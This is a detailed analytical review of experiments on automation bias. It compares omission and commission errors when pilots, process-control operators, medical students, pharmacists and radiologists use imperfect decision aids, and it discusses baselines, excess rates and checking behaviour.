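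Of all the flight studies, this one comes closest to having a baseline for commission errors. Crews could pick the wrong engine with either checklist, so the 25% roughly indicates how often pilots make this mistake without an automated system prompting it. The excess over that baseline is 50 percentage points, somewhat more than the excess omission rate among Skitka's students. However, this result comes from a single emergency, and the percentages could represent very few crews. With four crews in each group, for example, 75% and 25% would mean three crews and one crew.

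Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick tested professional pilots for both kinds of error in a study published in 1998. According to Aviation Today, the pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. The automation failed several times without alerting the pilots, and they missed 55% of these failures. They also received a false engine-fire message from the crew alerting system, which monitors the engines and displays warnings. Every pilot shut down the engine, although no other instrument showed a fire.

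The gap between 55% and 100% is weak evidence about which error pilots are more prone to. The omission rate averages over several events, while the commission rate comes from a single event, a fire warning. Pilots may obey a fire warning because waiting could be catastrophic, but they might well question a wrong suggestion about a radio frequency. To compare the two tendencies, researchers would need several missed events and several false messages of similar seriousness. The baselines also differ. Hardly any pilot would shut down an engine for fire with no sign of one, so nearly all of the 100% is probably due to the message. Some of the 55% would have occurred without automation, but how much is unknown. Skitka ran the experiment with 80 students to find out how often omission errors occur without automation, but the 3% she found for students pressing buttons can't be assumed to apply to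 pilots flying an airliner.

The pilots who shut down the engine broke their own rule for what was safe. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded them of five other indicators of an engine fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine on. Their answers make it hard to defend the shutdowns as a precaution against leaving a burning engine running, and they are stronger evidence of a bias than a standard imposed by researchers would be. However, the pilots' rule is easier to endorse at a desk than with a fire warning on the display. *Aviation Today* also raises the possibility of self-doubt, in which a pilot who has not been following events closely may assume that the computer has noticed something they missed.

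Some pilots did not realize that they had broken the rule, because they remembered other indications of fire that would have confirmed the message but were never there. Mosier and colleagues called this "phantom memory". The pilots may have formed these memories during the emergency, if they expected signs of fire and took a quick look as confirmation, or afterward, to make sense of what they had done. Either way, researchers cannot rely on a pilot's own account to tell whether a commission error came from failing to check or from misreading what the pilot checked. The same doubt applies to the finding that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation made fewer errors, to the extent that it relies on self-reports.

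Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found phantom memory again in a 2001 study of two-person professional crews. Having a second trained pilot did not reliably prevent it or the accompanying engine shutdown. Two crews left the engine running, and both correctly reported that no other instrument had shown a fire. That is too few crews to establish that reading the instruments accurately led them to leave it running, but their reports show that the contrary evidence was visible.

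## Process-control experiments with missing and wrong diagnoses

In the flight studies, researchers could see that people followed a false message but often couldn't tell whether they had checked it first. Process-control simulations reduce this problem by hiding each instrument reading until the operator clicks on it, so there is a record of which readings each operator opened before accepting the aid's diagnosis. Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology did much of this work. In the group's only experiment with figures for both omission and commission errors, operators who had practiced with a perfect aid made the two errors about equally often the first time each was possible.

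### How AutoCAMS works

In AutoCAMS, five subsystems keep oxygen, carbon dioxide, temperature and other conditions in a spacecraft cabin within target ranges. They run by themselves until a fault occurs, such as a leaking valve or a failed sensor. A master alarm then turns red, and an aid called AFIRA displays a diagnosis. The operator selects a repair from a menu or, in the most automated version, confirms the aid's plan. The repair takes 60 seconds and works only if the diagnosis was right.

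Operators can check a diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent values, each of which stays visible for 10 seconds after a click. Most faults take two to four readings to confirm. For the most complex faults, operators must also adjust the system and watch what happens. Meanwhile, they must record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears at random times.

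Manzey's group typically trained engineering students for several hours and warned them to check the aid because it could fail. Because of that instruction, the objection that full checking may not be worth the effort is weaker here than in a workplace.

Most of these experiments test the first failure, which is the first time an operator sees a previously correct aid be wrong. Each operator can supply only one such result, so the conditional rate is the share of operators who make the error. Wickens argues in his talk on automation failures that people cope especially badly with the first failure because it is totally unexpected.

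### Commission errors at the first wrong diagnosis

The group's experiments produced very different commission rates. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey found that 74% of operators followed the first wrong diagnosis. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) cite a rate of 21% for a training experiment published in 2008 and report two larger experiments of their own.

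| Experiment | Failures the operators had already met | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Training experiment (2008) | Wrong diagnoses in practice, for some operators | 21% (about 5 of 24) |
| Bahner and colleagues | Missed faults, but no wrong diagnosis | 74% (17 of 23) |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | None | 43% (18 of 42) |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | None | 20% (9 of 44) |
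| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | One wrong diagnosis | 5% (2 of 44) |

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 21% and 74%, even in such small experiments. The 95% confidence intervals, roughly 9–40% and 54–88%, do not overlap.

Practice with wrong diagnoses may have lowered the rate in the training experiment, but it can't explain the 20% in Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, because those operators had never seen the aid fail. Differences in skill are a plausible explanation. Operators in the 74% experiment had one four-hour session of manual practice before they used the aid. Those in the 43% experiment had a similar session and passed a written test. Those in the 20% experiment also had to pass a 45-minute practical test on a second day to take part. But none of the experiments varied training time or selection alone, so this explanation is a guess.

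Manzey and colleagues' first experiment also included a control group of 14 operators who diagnosed the same fault without the aid. Thirteen got it right, so the error rate was 7% without the aid and 43% with it, an excess of 36 percentage points. If the one unaided operator who got it wrong chose a different diagnosis from the aid's, the excess would be the full 43 points. A group of 14 gives only a rough baseline, but the fault was clearly not hard for trained people.

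The aid was still useful overall. When it was right, nearly every first repair was correct, compared with about 91% in the unaided group. Since a correct diagnosis raised accuracy by 9 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 36, the aid improves accuracy overall as long as it is wrong less than about one time in five. That threshold is close to the break-even point in Skitka's flight task.

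### Missed faults in the same task

In both of Manzey and colleagues' experiments, the alarm announced every fault, so operators could not make omission errors. Bahner and colleagues tested both omission and commission errors. Their operators worked with the aid for 100 minutes and encountered 14 faults. The aid raised no alarm for faults 10 and 13 and gave a wrong diagnosis for fault 14. About half of the operators had already practiced with an aid that missed two of ten faults. The others had practiced with an aid that made no errors and knew only from the instructions that it could fail.

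| | Practiced with a perfect aid | Practiced with missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Omission errors, first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Omission errors, second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Commission errors, wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Operators who had practiced with a perfect aid made omission and commission errors about equally often the first time each was possible. After the aid missed one fault, their omission rate fell from 80% to 22%. Averaging over several failures therefore gives a lower omission rate than counting only the first. The 41% omission rate in Skitka's flight task was an average over six events the aid missed, and it may combine a high early rate with lower later ones.

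These percentages are based on very few people. They are consistent with 8 of 10 operators at the first missed fault and 2 of 9 at the second, but the group had at least 11 members, and Bahner and colleagues don't explain why some are missing from the count. The difference between 80% and 18% is still statistically significant (p < 0.01).

The scoring was also lenient. Operators were scored as making an omission error only if they failed to acknowledge the fault before a reading passed the outer limit of its range, so someone who noticed it late could still avoid one.

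The experiment had no unaided group, so it can't be used to calculate an excess rate. The operators who had practiced with missed faults are a rough substitute. Only 18% of them missed fault 10, which suggests that the fault's difficulty doesn't explain most of the 80% miss rate in the other group.

The operators who missed the fault were still monitoring the system. In quiet periods before the earlier faults, the group that had practiced with a perfect aid opened about 14 readings a minute, compared with 19 in the other group. Operators who caught the first fault the aid missed had not checked the system significantly more than those who failed to catch it, so how often people checked does not explain who made the error. Those who made it may have opened the wrong readings, or opened the right ones without taking them in.

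### What people learn from the aid's failures

Practice with missed faults made operators watch the system more closely when the aid was silent, but it did not make them check the aid's diagnoses more carefully. With or without this practice, they opened about 60% of the relevant readings on average before accepting a diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues contrast this with an experiment the group reported in 2006, in which operators practiced with wrong diagnoses. Those operators later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely when the aid was silent.

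Operators therefore seem to lose confidence in the function that failed but not in the whole aid. This fits Meyer's distinction between reliance and compliance better than Dixon and colleagues' finding that false alarms can also reduce reliance. The type of failure may explain the difference. A wrong diagnosis in AutoCAMS comes with a real fault, so it gives operators no reason to doubt the alarm. In Dixon and colleagues' work, people had to decide whether to trust the same system that produced the false alarms when it gave no alarm.

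The evidence is better for checking than for errors. The aid had missed two faults in the main session for every operator before it gave the wrong diagnosis, so the equal commission rates do not compare people who had experienced missed faults with people who hadn't. Each group also had only about a dozen operators, so the experiment could have detected only a very large difference. The figures for checking avoid the first problem because they come from the first nine faults, before the aid had failed in the main session. The 2006 result about monitoring during silence came from an exploratory analysis.

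Manzey and colleagues' second experiment tested whether seeing an early wrong diagnosis prevents later commission errors. For half of the 88 students, the session began with a wrong diagnosis. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. Only 2 of the 44 students who saw the early error followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the other 44.

In the longer sessions, students who had experienced an early failure opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for the others. Their trust in the aid recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking at the higher rate, so trust ratings would have been a poor guide to how carefully they were working.

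A longer run of correct diagnoses did not lead to more errors. Six students made a commission error after 5 correct diagnoses, and five did so after 20. Among students with no earlier failure, the rate was lower after the longer run (14% against 27%), though the difference is only three people. This counts against the idea that people grow steadily more prone to commission errors as an aid keeps working, but the longest session lasted only two hours, and operators may use the same system for years.

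### Opening a reading without noticing what it shows

The logs separate operators who checked too little from those who checked fully and still accepted the wrong diagnosis:

| Experiment | Commission errors | Opened too few readings | Opened every necessary reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 17 | about 80% | about 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 18 | 7 (39%) | 11 (61%) |
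| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 11 | 6 (55%) | 5 (45%) |

In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, operators followed the wrong diagnosis mainly because they checked too little, as they had earlier in the session. They had opened 49% of the relevant readings for the first nine faults, while operators who later caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89%.

In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, operators who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened about as many of the necessary readings as those who caught it. But the operators who caught it slowed down when the readings contradicted the diagnosis, while those who followed it spent no longer on each reading than when the aid was right. They probably hadn't noticed the contradiction, since noticing it would probably have slowed them down even if they then decided to trust the aid.

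The second experiment tested this more directly, using a procedure that Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey first reported in *Misuse of automation*. The simulation stopped as soon as an operator accepted or rejected the final diagnosis. The operator then had to report what the aid had diagnosed, which readings they had opened and how the critical readings related to each other.

Of the 11 operators who had accepted the wrong diagnosis, 6 had not opened every necessary reading. Another 4 had opened them all but could not report correctly what they showed. The other one knew that the readings contradicted the aid but could give no clear reason for following it. By comparison, 4 of the 77 operators who had rejected the diagnosis failed to recall all the necessary readings they had checked.

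Reichenbach and colleagues call this pattern a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which people carry out the usual checks without paying attention to the results. But inattention alone doesn't explain what the four operators remembered. Three of them reported that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, as it should have been if the aid was right, when it was actually much lower. If they had only been inattentive, they might have forgotten the value instead. They may have misread it because they expected it to be normal, or filled in the memory afterward, like the pilots who remembered signs of a fire that never existed.

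The recall test also lacks a comparison with correct diagnoses. A reading that contradicts the aid is memorable to someone who notices the contradiction, so it isn't surprising that operators who rejected the diagnosis remembered more. Researchers could stop the simulation after a correct diagnosis and ask operators about ordinary readings they had just checked. If operators remembered those poorly too, weak recall would be a normal result of routine checking rather than specific to commission errors.

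Even so, the logs show that requiring operators to open every reading would not prevent many of these errors. The logs also record clicks rather than attention, so an operator who opens all the readings gets a perfect checking score even if they take none of them in.

### Wrong advice compared with missing advice

In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, the wrong diagnosis came after two missed faults, so operators had some reason to expect trouble. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, avoided this problem by testing the two kinds of failure in separate groups. Participants in a process-control simulation first completed several trials with a perfect aid. The aid then unexpectedly gave one group wrong advice and another group no advice. A control group worked without an aid.

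When advice was missing, people took longer and their diagnoses were somewhat less accurate. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more.

This is good evidence that wrong advice can be worse than none, but it doesn't show that commission errors are more common than omission errors. Participants may have been alerted to faults even when the advice was missing. In *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, a follow-up based on the same method, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues kept the master alarm on for every fault. When the advice disappeared, participants still knew that something had broken and that they had to diagnose it themselves. They could choose the wrong repair, but the lack of advice could not make them overlook a fault. If the 2015 experiment used the alarm in the same way, its comparison doesn't measure omission errors either.

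In the follow-up, 49 participants used AutoCAMS at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m. Clegg and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of each person's attempted repairs that were correct.

| Advice | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0.89 |
| Wrong (first failure) | 0.17 |
| Missing (second failure) | 0.66 |

The accuracy score covers all attempted repairs, not just the first, so an accuracy of 0.17 does not mean that 83% of people made a commission error. Someone who followed the wrong advice and then immediately found the right repair would score 0.5. For the average to be 0.17, many participants must have made several wrong repairs or never found the right one. They had far less training than the Berlin students, with 30 to 40 minutes of slides and a five-minute practice session, so they may not have known what to do after the advised repair failed.

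The order of the failures probably exaggerates the gap between wrong and missing advice. Everyone received the wrong advice first, so when the advice later went missing, they already knew the aid could fail. They also took more diagnostic steps before attempting a repair. Wickens and colleagues used separate groups, so order cannot explain the difference they found.

In the follow-up, more checking did not reliably improve accuracy. Participants tested at 5 a.m. took more diagnostic steps when the advice was wrong than when it had been right, while those tested at 5 p.m. did not. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. Participants had so little training that their difficulty may have been interpreting the readings rather than remembering to open them.

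Asking people to be more attentive may not help much either. In *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance* (2014), Clegg, Vieane and colleagues gave participants instructions meant to make them feel more or less engaged and accountable. The first failure of the diagnostic aid seriously impaired their performance, and there were comparatively few differences between the two sets of instructions. This tests accountability more directly than the earlier finding that pilots who felt accountable made fewer errors, because the researchers tried to change how accountable people felt instead of only asking them about it.

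When automation first fails, the resulting error can't always be classified as only omission or only commission. Wickens describes an experiment in which participants used automation to guide a simulated robotic arm past obstacles. The guidance was correct for six trials, but on the seventh it directed the arm into a table, and the hazard warning also failed. Participants who hit the table made a commission error by following the wrong guidance and an omission error by missing a hazard that the system should have flagged. The number of collisions doesn't show how much each failure contributed.

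## Electronic prescribing experiments with missed and false alerts

In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, medical students worked both with and without alerts, which provides a baseline for both omission and commission errors. Most of the flight and process-control experiments lack a baseline for commission errors.

### Nine patients and three kinds of alerts

The 120 students were in the final two years of a medical degree in Australia. Each prescribed for nine fictional patients, using a short case history and a list of requested drugs. One drug on each list was dangerous for the patient because it was the wrong drug, had the wrong dose, interacted with another drug or duplicated one. A clinical pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

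For three patients, the software correctly warned about the dangerous drug. For another three, the alerts were off, and the students knew this. For the remaining three, the software missed the dangerous drug and raised a false alert about a safe one. Lyell and colleagues assigned patients to these conditions at random, so case difficulty should not explain the differences between conditions.

After an alert, the student had to either remove the drug or override the alert and give a reason. A link in the alert opened the Australian Medicines Handbook, a standard drug reference. Students could also open it from the order screen when there was no alert. The instructions described the alerts as highly accurate but occasionally wrong and told students to "always double check" with the reference. If the alerts and the reference disagreed, students were to trust the reference.

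The alerts were much less accurate than described. Each student was due to see three true alerts and three false ones, so only about half were right.

### How the ranking changes

| | Omission errors | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| With wrong alerts | 277 of 356 scenarios (77.8%) | 229 of 356 scenarios (64.3%) |
| With no alerts | 159 of 324 scenarios (49.1%) | 24 of 324 scenarios (7.4%) |
| Excess rate | 28.7 points | 56.9 points |
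| Right without alerts | 50.9% | 92.6% |
| Excess as a share of decisions otherwise right | 56% | 61% |

The conditional rate of omission errors was 13.5 percentage points higher than that of commission errors. The evidence for this difference is moderate. Lyell and colleagues tested it separately in three types of scenario and found it statistically significant only in the type with an interruption, although the omission rate was at least 10 points higher in all three.

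The excess rate is 28 points higher for commission errors than for omission errors, because students with no alerts already missed almost half of the dangerous drugs but rarely left out a safe one.

The excess rate has a weakness of its own, because the baseline limits how high it can go. If 49.1% of students would miss the dangerous drug anyway, bad software can add at most 50.9 points. For the safe drug it can add up to 92.6 points. Dividing each excess by its limit gives the share of otherwise right decisions that the software turned into errors:

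omission: 28.7 ÷ 50.9 = 56%

commission: 56.9 ÷ 92.6 = 61%

The two error rates are now close, and the five-point gap between them could easily be due to chance. Studies of AI advice calculate a similar figure from each person's own first answer, but here it has to come from group averages because no student saw the same patient twice.

That calculation assumes that everyone who would make the error without alerts also makes it with wrong ones. Out of 100 students, about 49 would miss the dangerous drug unaided, and about 78 miss it with wrong alerts. If all 49 are among the 78, the software misled 29 of the other 51. But suppose the false alert prompted 5 of the 49 to check the drug reference, where they noticed the real problem. The software must then have misled 34 of the 51, or 67%. Correcting even 3 of the 49 would make omission errors the more common type again.

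The third measure best shows how easily the software misleads someone who would otherwise decide correctly, and it suggests that false alerts and missed alerts were about equally misleading. The excess rate is more useful to a hospital that wants to know how much extra harm a failure does, and in this experiment false alerts clearly added more errors than missed alerts did.

When alerts were wrong, students missed about twice as many wrong drugs (116 vs. 57) and drug interactions (60 vs. 28) as when there were no alerts, but only about a third more wrong doses (72 vs. 55). The absence of an alert may have reassured students less about doses, or they may have already missed so many wrong doses without alerts that the number could not rise as much.

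### Correct alerts, interruptions and longer lists

When the alerts were right, students missed the dangerous drug in 8.3% of scenarios, 40.8 percentage points less than with no alerts. Students who overrode a correct alert often said that the drug was meant to treat the patient's condition or that the patient already took it. Correct alerts made little difference to how often students left out a safe drug (5.3% versus 7.4%).

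A scenario with correct alerts prevents an average of 0.43 errors compared with no alerts, and a scenario with wrong alerts adds 0.86. If both kinds of error count equally, the software prevents more errors than it causes as long as it fails on fewer than roughly one patient in three. If only missed dangers count, the threshold rises to nearly 60%. Students would probably stop trusting software that failed so often, which would change both figures.

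The nine scenarios also differed in difficulty. Students had to prescribe three drugs in six of them and eight in the other three, which also included more symptoms, test results and other details. In three of the shorter scenarios, the software interrupted students while they were viewing drug information and made them calculate a dose before continuing.

| | Omission, no alerts | Omission, wrong alerts | Commission, no alerts | Commission, wrong alerts |
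|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three drugs | 45.8% | 79.2% | 3.3% | 69.2% |
| Three drugs, interrupted | 54.8% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 59.5% |
| Eight drugs | 48.3% | 75.0% | 12.5% | 64.2% |

Neither interruptions nor longer lists significantly changed the error rates with wrong alerts. The ranking reverses in every row, so the reversal doesn't depend on one type of scenario. Lyell and colleagues excluded scenarios in which the interruption never occurred, 36 with no alerts and 4 with wrong alerts, which could have made the groups less comparable. But the ranking still reverses without any of the interrupted scenarios, with excess rates of 30 points for omission errors and 59 for commission errors.

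The null results are weaker evidence than they may seem. Lyell and colleagues chose the number of students to detect differences of 25 points or more, so they could have missed an effect of 10 points. The interruptions were also mild, because the half-finished order stayed on the screen and showed students where they had stopped. A separate analysis of mental workload showed that students found the eight-drug scenarios more demanding, but they missed almost as many dangerous drugs in the short scenarios, even without alerts.

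Still, the result for longer lists counts against the idea that people make omission errors because searching a whole case takes too much effort. When an alert flagged one drug, a student had two others to check on a three-drug list and seven on an eight-drug list. If effort were the main obstacle, omission errors should have been noticeably less common with the short list, but they were not.

### Which drugs the students looked up

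The software logged every use of the drug reference. A later analysis of the same experiment, *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019), compared these look-ups with the students' errors. It left out the interrupted scenarios, so its rates differ slightly from the earlier totals.

| | Looked up the drug | Error after looking it up | Error without looking it up |
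|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous drug, no alerts | 47.1% | 35.4% | 57.5% |
| Dangerous drug, correct alert | 44.2% | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| Dangerous drug, missed by the software | 15.4% | 45.9% | 82.8% |
| Safe drug, false alert | 48.9% | 45.9% | 82.8% |

When a drug had an alert, students looked it up about half the time, whether the alert was right or wrong. When the dangerous drug had no alert but another drug did, they looked up the dangerous drug in fewer than one in six scenarios.

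As the last two rows show, omission and commission errors were equally common among students who looked up the relevant drug, and also equally common among those who did not. The match is a coincidence, but it means that the higher conditional rate for omission errors in this analysis comes entirely from the difference in how often students looked up the drug. This fits the theory that an alert makes checking easier by showing people where to look.

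Fewer look-ups, however, explain only part of the increase in errors when the system failed to warn about a dangerous drug. If students with wrong alerts had looked up the drug just 15.4% of the time but had otherwise made errors at the same rates as students with no alerts, they would have missed it in 54% of scenarios, up from 47%. They actually missed it in 77%.

That estimate may be too low, because the students who stopped looking things up could have been those who most needed to. But even if every additional skipped look-up had led to a miss, the total would have been only about 68%. The lack of an alert apparently also affected students who would not have opened the reference anyway. Perhaps they had doubts about a drug and were reassured when no alert appeared. *When Silence Signals Safety*, an editorial on AI in pharmacies, warns of the same problem in systems that hide alerts they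 classify as low risk.

Opening the right page often did not prevent errors. Lyell and colleagues compare this with the "looking-but-not-seeing" effect in process control, but the comparison is weaker for omission errors because students with no alerts also missed the danger after 35.4% of look-ups. Much of the 45.9% rate with wrong alerts therefore probably reflects trouble understanding or applying the information. The difference between the two rates could be due to chance, since the wrong-alert group had only 37 look-ups.

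The effect of the alert is much clearer for commission errors. Without alerts, students left out the safe drug in about 8% of these scenarios, so ordinary confusion is unlikely to explain the 45.9% error rate among students who had looked the drug up in a reference. Drug references list many warnings, and a student who expects to find a problem may decide that one of them applies.

Viewing times are consistent with the idea that more careful checking prevents errors. When students opened the reference, those who left out a falsely flagged drug spent 23.6% of their time reading the reference, compared with 29.7% for those who kept the drug. The gap for omission errors was smaller (24.7% for students who made the error and 28.4% for those who didn't). These are correlations, and students who know more about drugs might both read with more interest and make fewer errors.

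Students spent a smaller share of their time reading the reference in eight-drug scenarios (19.5%) than in three-drug scenarios (33.6%). The eight-drug scenarios took about twice as long, so students read the reference for very roughly a minute in each. They seem to have spent about the same time checking regardless of the number of drugs.

### Whether the false alert hid the real problem

Whenever the software failed to flag a danger in this experiment, it also gave a false alert on another drug. The 77.8% omission rate may therefore overstate how often students miss a danger when the software gives no alert at all. A false alert could take up attention the student would have given to the other drugs, or lead the student to think the patient's problem has been found.

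The design of the scenarios may have encouraged that second mistake. Each patient had exactly one dangerous drug, and the software never raised more than one alert per patient. A student who noticed the pattern and believed the false alert had no reason to keep looking.

It is also possible that false alerts help. Dixon and colleagues found that false alarms made people watch the underlying data even when the aid was silent, and a student who catches a false alert might start to doubt the software when it gives no alert. Students spent more of their time in the reference with wrong alerts (26.6%) than with correct ones (18.2%), though less than with no alerts (34%). But they rarely looked up the dangerous drug, so little of this extra reading could have helped them find it.

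The published totals alone imply that students made both errors in at least 150 of the 356 scenarios, giving the patient a dangerous drug and withholding a safe one. A rough reconstruction from the p-values that Lyell and colleagues report gives about 190 scenarios, compared with about 178 if the two errors were unrelated.

Students who rejected the false alert were somewhat more likely to catch the real problem as well. This counts against the idea that investigating a false alert leaves too little attention for anything else, because those students would then have caught the real problem less often. The students also had no time limit. The result is equally consistent with students ending their search once they believed the alert and with some students being more careful than others.

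Two more conditions would help settle the matter, one in which the software only misses the dangerous drug and one in which it only raises the false alert. If the omission rate were much lower in the first condition than in the original experiment, the false alert must have kept participants from noticing the dangerous drug.

### From medical students to practising clinicians

The students usually didn't look up the dangerous drug, even though they had been told to double-check. The experiment differs from hospital work in ways that could raise or lower error rates, so this result doesn't show that busy doctors, who get no such reminder, would do worse.

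Experience should reduce both kinds of error. Only 5.8% of the students had previous training in electronic prescribing, and most rated their knowledge of medicines as no better than fair. A doctor who has prescribed a drug hundreds of times may not need a reference to recognize a false alert or a dangerous dose. Doctors also have real patients to worry about. But unlike the students, they work under time pressure and have other tasks competing for their attention.

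The commission rate seems especially likely to be lower in hospitals than in the experiment. Students faced no consequences for leaving out a safe drug, and were told to handle any problem by not prescribing the drug, whereas a doctor who withholds a necessary drug has to find another treatment. Doctors also see so many unhelpful alerts that they override as many as 95% of them (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*). These differences don't give doctors more reason to check a prescription when no alert appears, so the omission rate in hospitals may be closer to the rate in the experiment.

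Wrong prescribing advice can also mislead practising doctors. Lyell and colleagues describe an experiment by Kate Goddard and colleagues in which general practitioners chose drugs for written cases before and after seeing computer advice. Wrong advice led some of them to abandon a correct choice. As in the student experiment, harder cases did not lead to more commission errors. Wrong advice similarly affects radiologists, and according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, experience reduces the effect but does not eliminate it.

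Nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment, with both types of error and a no-alert baseline, among practising doctors. The closest recent studies involve pharmacists. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, had two junior pharmacists review 213 real prescriptions. Each prescription got one review with a language model's help and one without. The model flagged all 62 inappropriate prescriptions and wrongly flagged 15 of the 151 appropriate ones. The pharmacists accepted 5 of the 15 false flags, a conditional commission rate of 33%.

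Even that rate may be too high. When experts later reviewed disputed prescriptions again, they decided that three they had originally approved were inappropriate. The pharmacists using the model had rejected all three, so by the revised judgments they accepted only 2 of 12 false flags, or 17%. The experts knew the study's results by then, which makes the revision less reliable.

Either figure is well below the students' 64.3%, but two pharmacists and about a dozen false flags are too few to show that professionals are generally more resistant. The model also displayed the relevant text from the drug's package insert with each flag, so checking took less effort than searching a reference.

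The study could not measure omission errors because the model flagged every inappropriate prescription. Average review time fell from 2.33 minutes to 1.12, and Liu and colleagues warn that busy pharmacists may pay too little attention to prescriptions without a flag. Such inattention would have caused no visible harm in this study, since all the unflagged prescriptions were appropriate.

Ong and colleagues used a model that missed some medication problems. Six pharmacists reviewing complex hospital cases identified 61% of the problems with the model's help and 46% without it, although the overall difference was not statistically significant. For dosing problems, their success rate fell from 52% without the model to 43% with it. They may have overlooked these problems because the model failed to flag them, or its bad advice may have led them to abandon a correct judgment. The accuracy score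 does not distinguish between the two.

Professionals do not always check less when they have an aid. Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, tracked the eye movements of 30 pharmacists as they compared photographs of dispensed pills with reference images. The pharmacists looked at the dispensed pills just as often when an AI system offered its opinion, and they spent longer on both images when its advice was wrong. Both images were already on the screen, so checking took only a glance. The students in the prescribing experiments had to choose a drug to look up and then read about it, and when the software gave no alert, they had no indication of which drug to choose.

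## Screening and diagnosis experiments

A radiologist can check an aid's output against the image already on the screen, without opening a drug reference or clicking on a gauge. The hard part is deciding what the image shows. Some aids mark suspicious spots and leave the interpretation to the radiologist, while others name a category or a diagnosis.

When aids marked or flagged images, readers consistently missed more of the cancers that the aid had missed. The effect of false alarms varied much more, from a large increase in errors to an apparent reduction. When aids name a diagnosis, one wrong answer can count as both an omission and a commission error, so error rates in these experiments are hard to compare with those from other tasks.

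### Cancers that the aid missed

In breast screening, a reader examines each woman's X-ray films and decides whether to recall her for further tests. Computer-aided detection programs mark areas that might be cancer. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues gave 20 British readers 60 cases with the output of one such program, R2 ImageChecker. Thirty of the women had cancer, and the researchers chose many cases in which the program had missed it. The program had put no marks on 9 of the 30 cancer cases and had marked only the wrong areas in another 11.

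The readers missed so many cancers that Alberdi and colleagues wondered whether the films were too hard. To find out, they had 19 other readers judge the same cases without the program.

| | Recalled with the aid | Recalled without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| 12 normal cases, false marks | 8% | 13% |
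| 18 normal cases, no marks | 6% | 12% |

For the unmarked cancers, the omission rate was 79% with the aid and 54% without it, a difference of 25 percentage points. Experienced readers who knew the cancers' locations judged that six of the 30 were probably invisible on the films. Without those six, the difference is 21 points, but this figure is based on only five unmarked cancers.

The researchers could not assign readers at random, so the two groups may also have differed in ways unrelated to the aid. Readers with the aid recalled fewer cases of every kind, including 9 points fewer of the correctly marked cancers, which missing marks cannot explain. If that 9-point gap reflects a general difference in how readily the two groups recalled women, the missing marks account for about 16 of the 25 points.

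A more recent experiment avoided this problem by testing the same people twice. According to the AuntMinnie news report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026), Yan Chen's group at the University of Nottingham had 10 readers judge 60 cases without AI, then again with it six weeks later. The AI had missed 14 cancers. The readers' median detection rate for those cancers fell from 71% to 39%, an excess omission rate of 32 points. Because everyone read without AI first, any other change in their reading between rounds would also appear as an effect of the AI.

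Both experiments used cancers that many readers miss anyway, but *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) included some that were easy to see. Radiologists decided whether each of 90 chest X-rays called for a follow-up CT scan, first without AI and then in three sessions with it. The researchers made up the AI's results, displayed each one on the image as "Normal" or "Abnormal" and read it aloud.

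Four of the images labeled "Normal" showed lung cancer. The radiologists missed 2.7% of these cancers without AI and between 20.7% and 33.0% with it, depending on the session. Difficulty alone cannot explain the misses with AI, since the radiologists found nearly all of the cancers without it. The analysis covers only five radiologists, so each rate comes from 20 judgments.

### Why false alarms had such different effects

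All three experiments also included false alarms and measured error rates on those cases without the aid. The table shows the error rates for cancers the aid missed and for normal cases it flagged. The row for Bernstein and colleagues comes from the session in which radiologists saw only the label and believed that the hospital would keep the AI's result on file.

| | Omission, no aid | Omission, with aid | Excess | Commission, no aid | Commission, with aid | Excess |
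|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alberdi and colleagues, unmarked cancers | 54% | 79% | +25 | 13% | 8% | −5 |
| Chen's experiment | 29% | 61% | +32 | 79% | 61% | −18 |
| Bernstein and colleagues | 2.7% | 33.0% | +30 | 51.4% | 86.0% | +35 |

The excess omission rates are similar, but the excess commission rates differ by more than 50 points. In Chen's experiment, both errors had a conditional rate of 61%, but the AI raised one by 32 points and lowered the other by 18.

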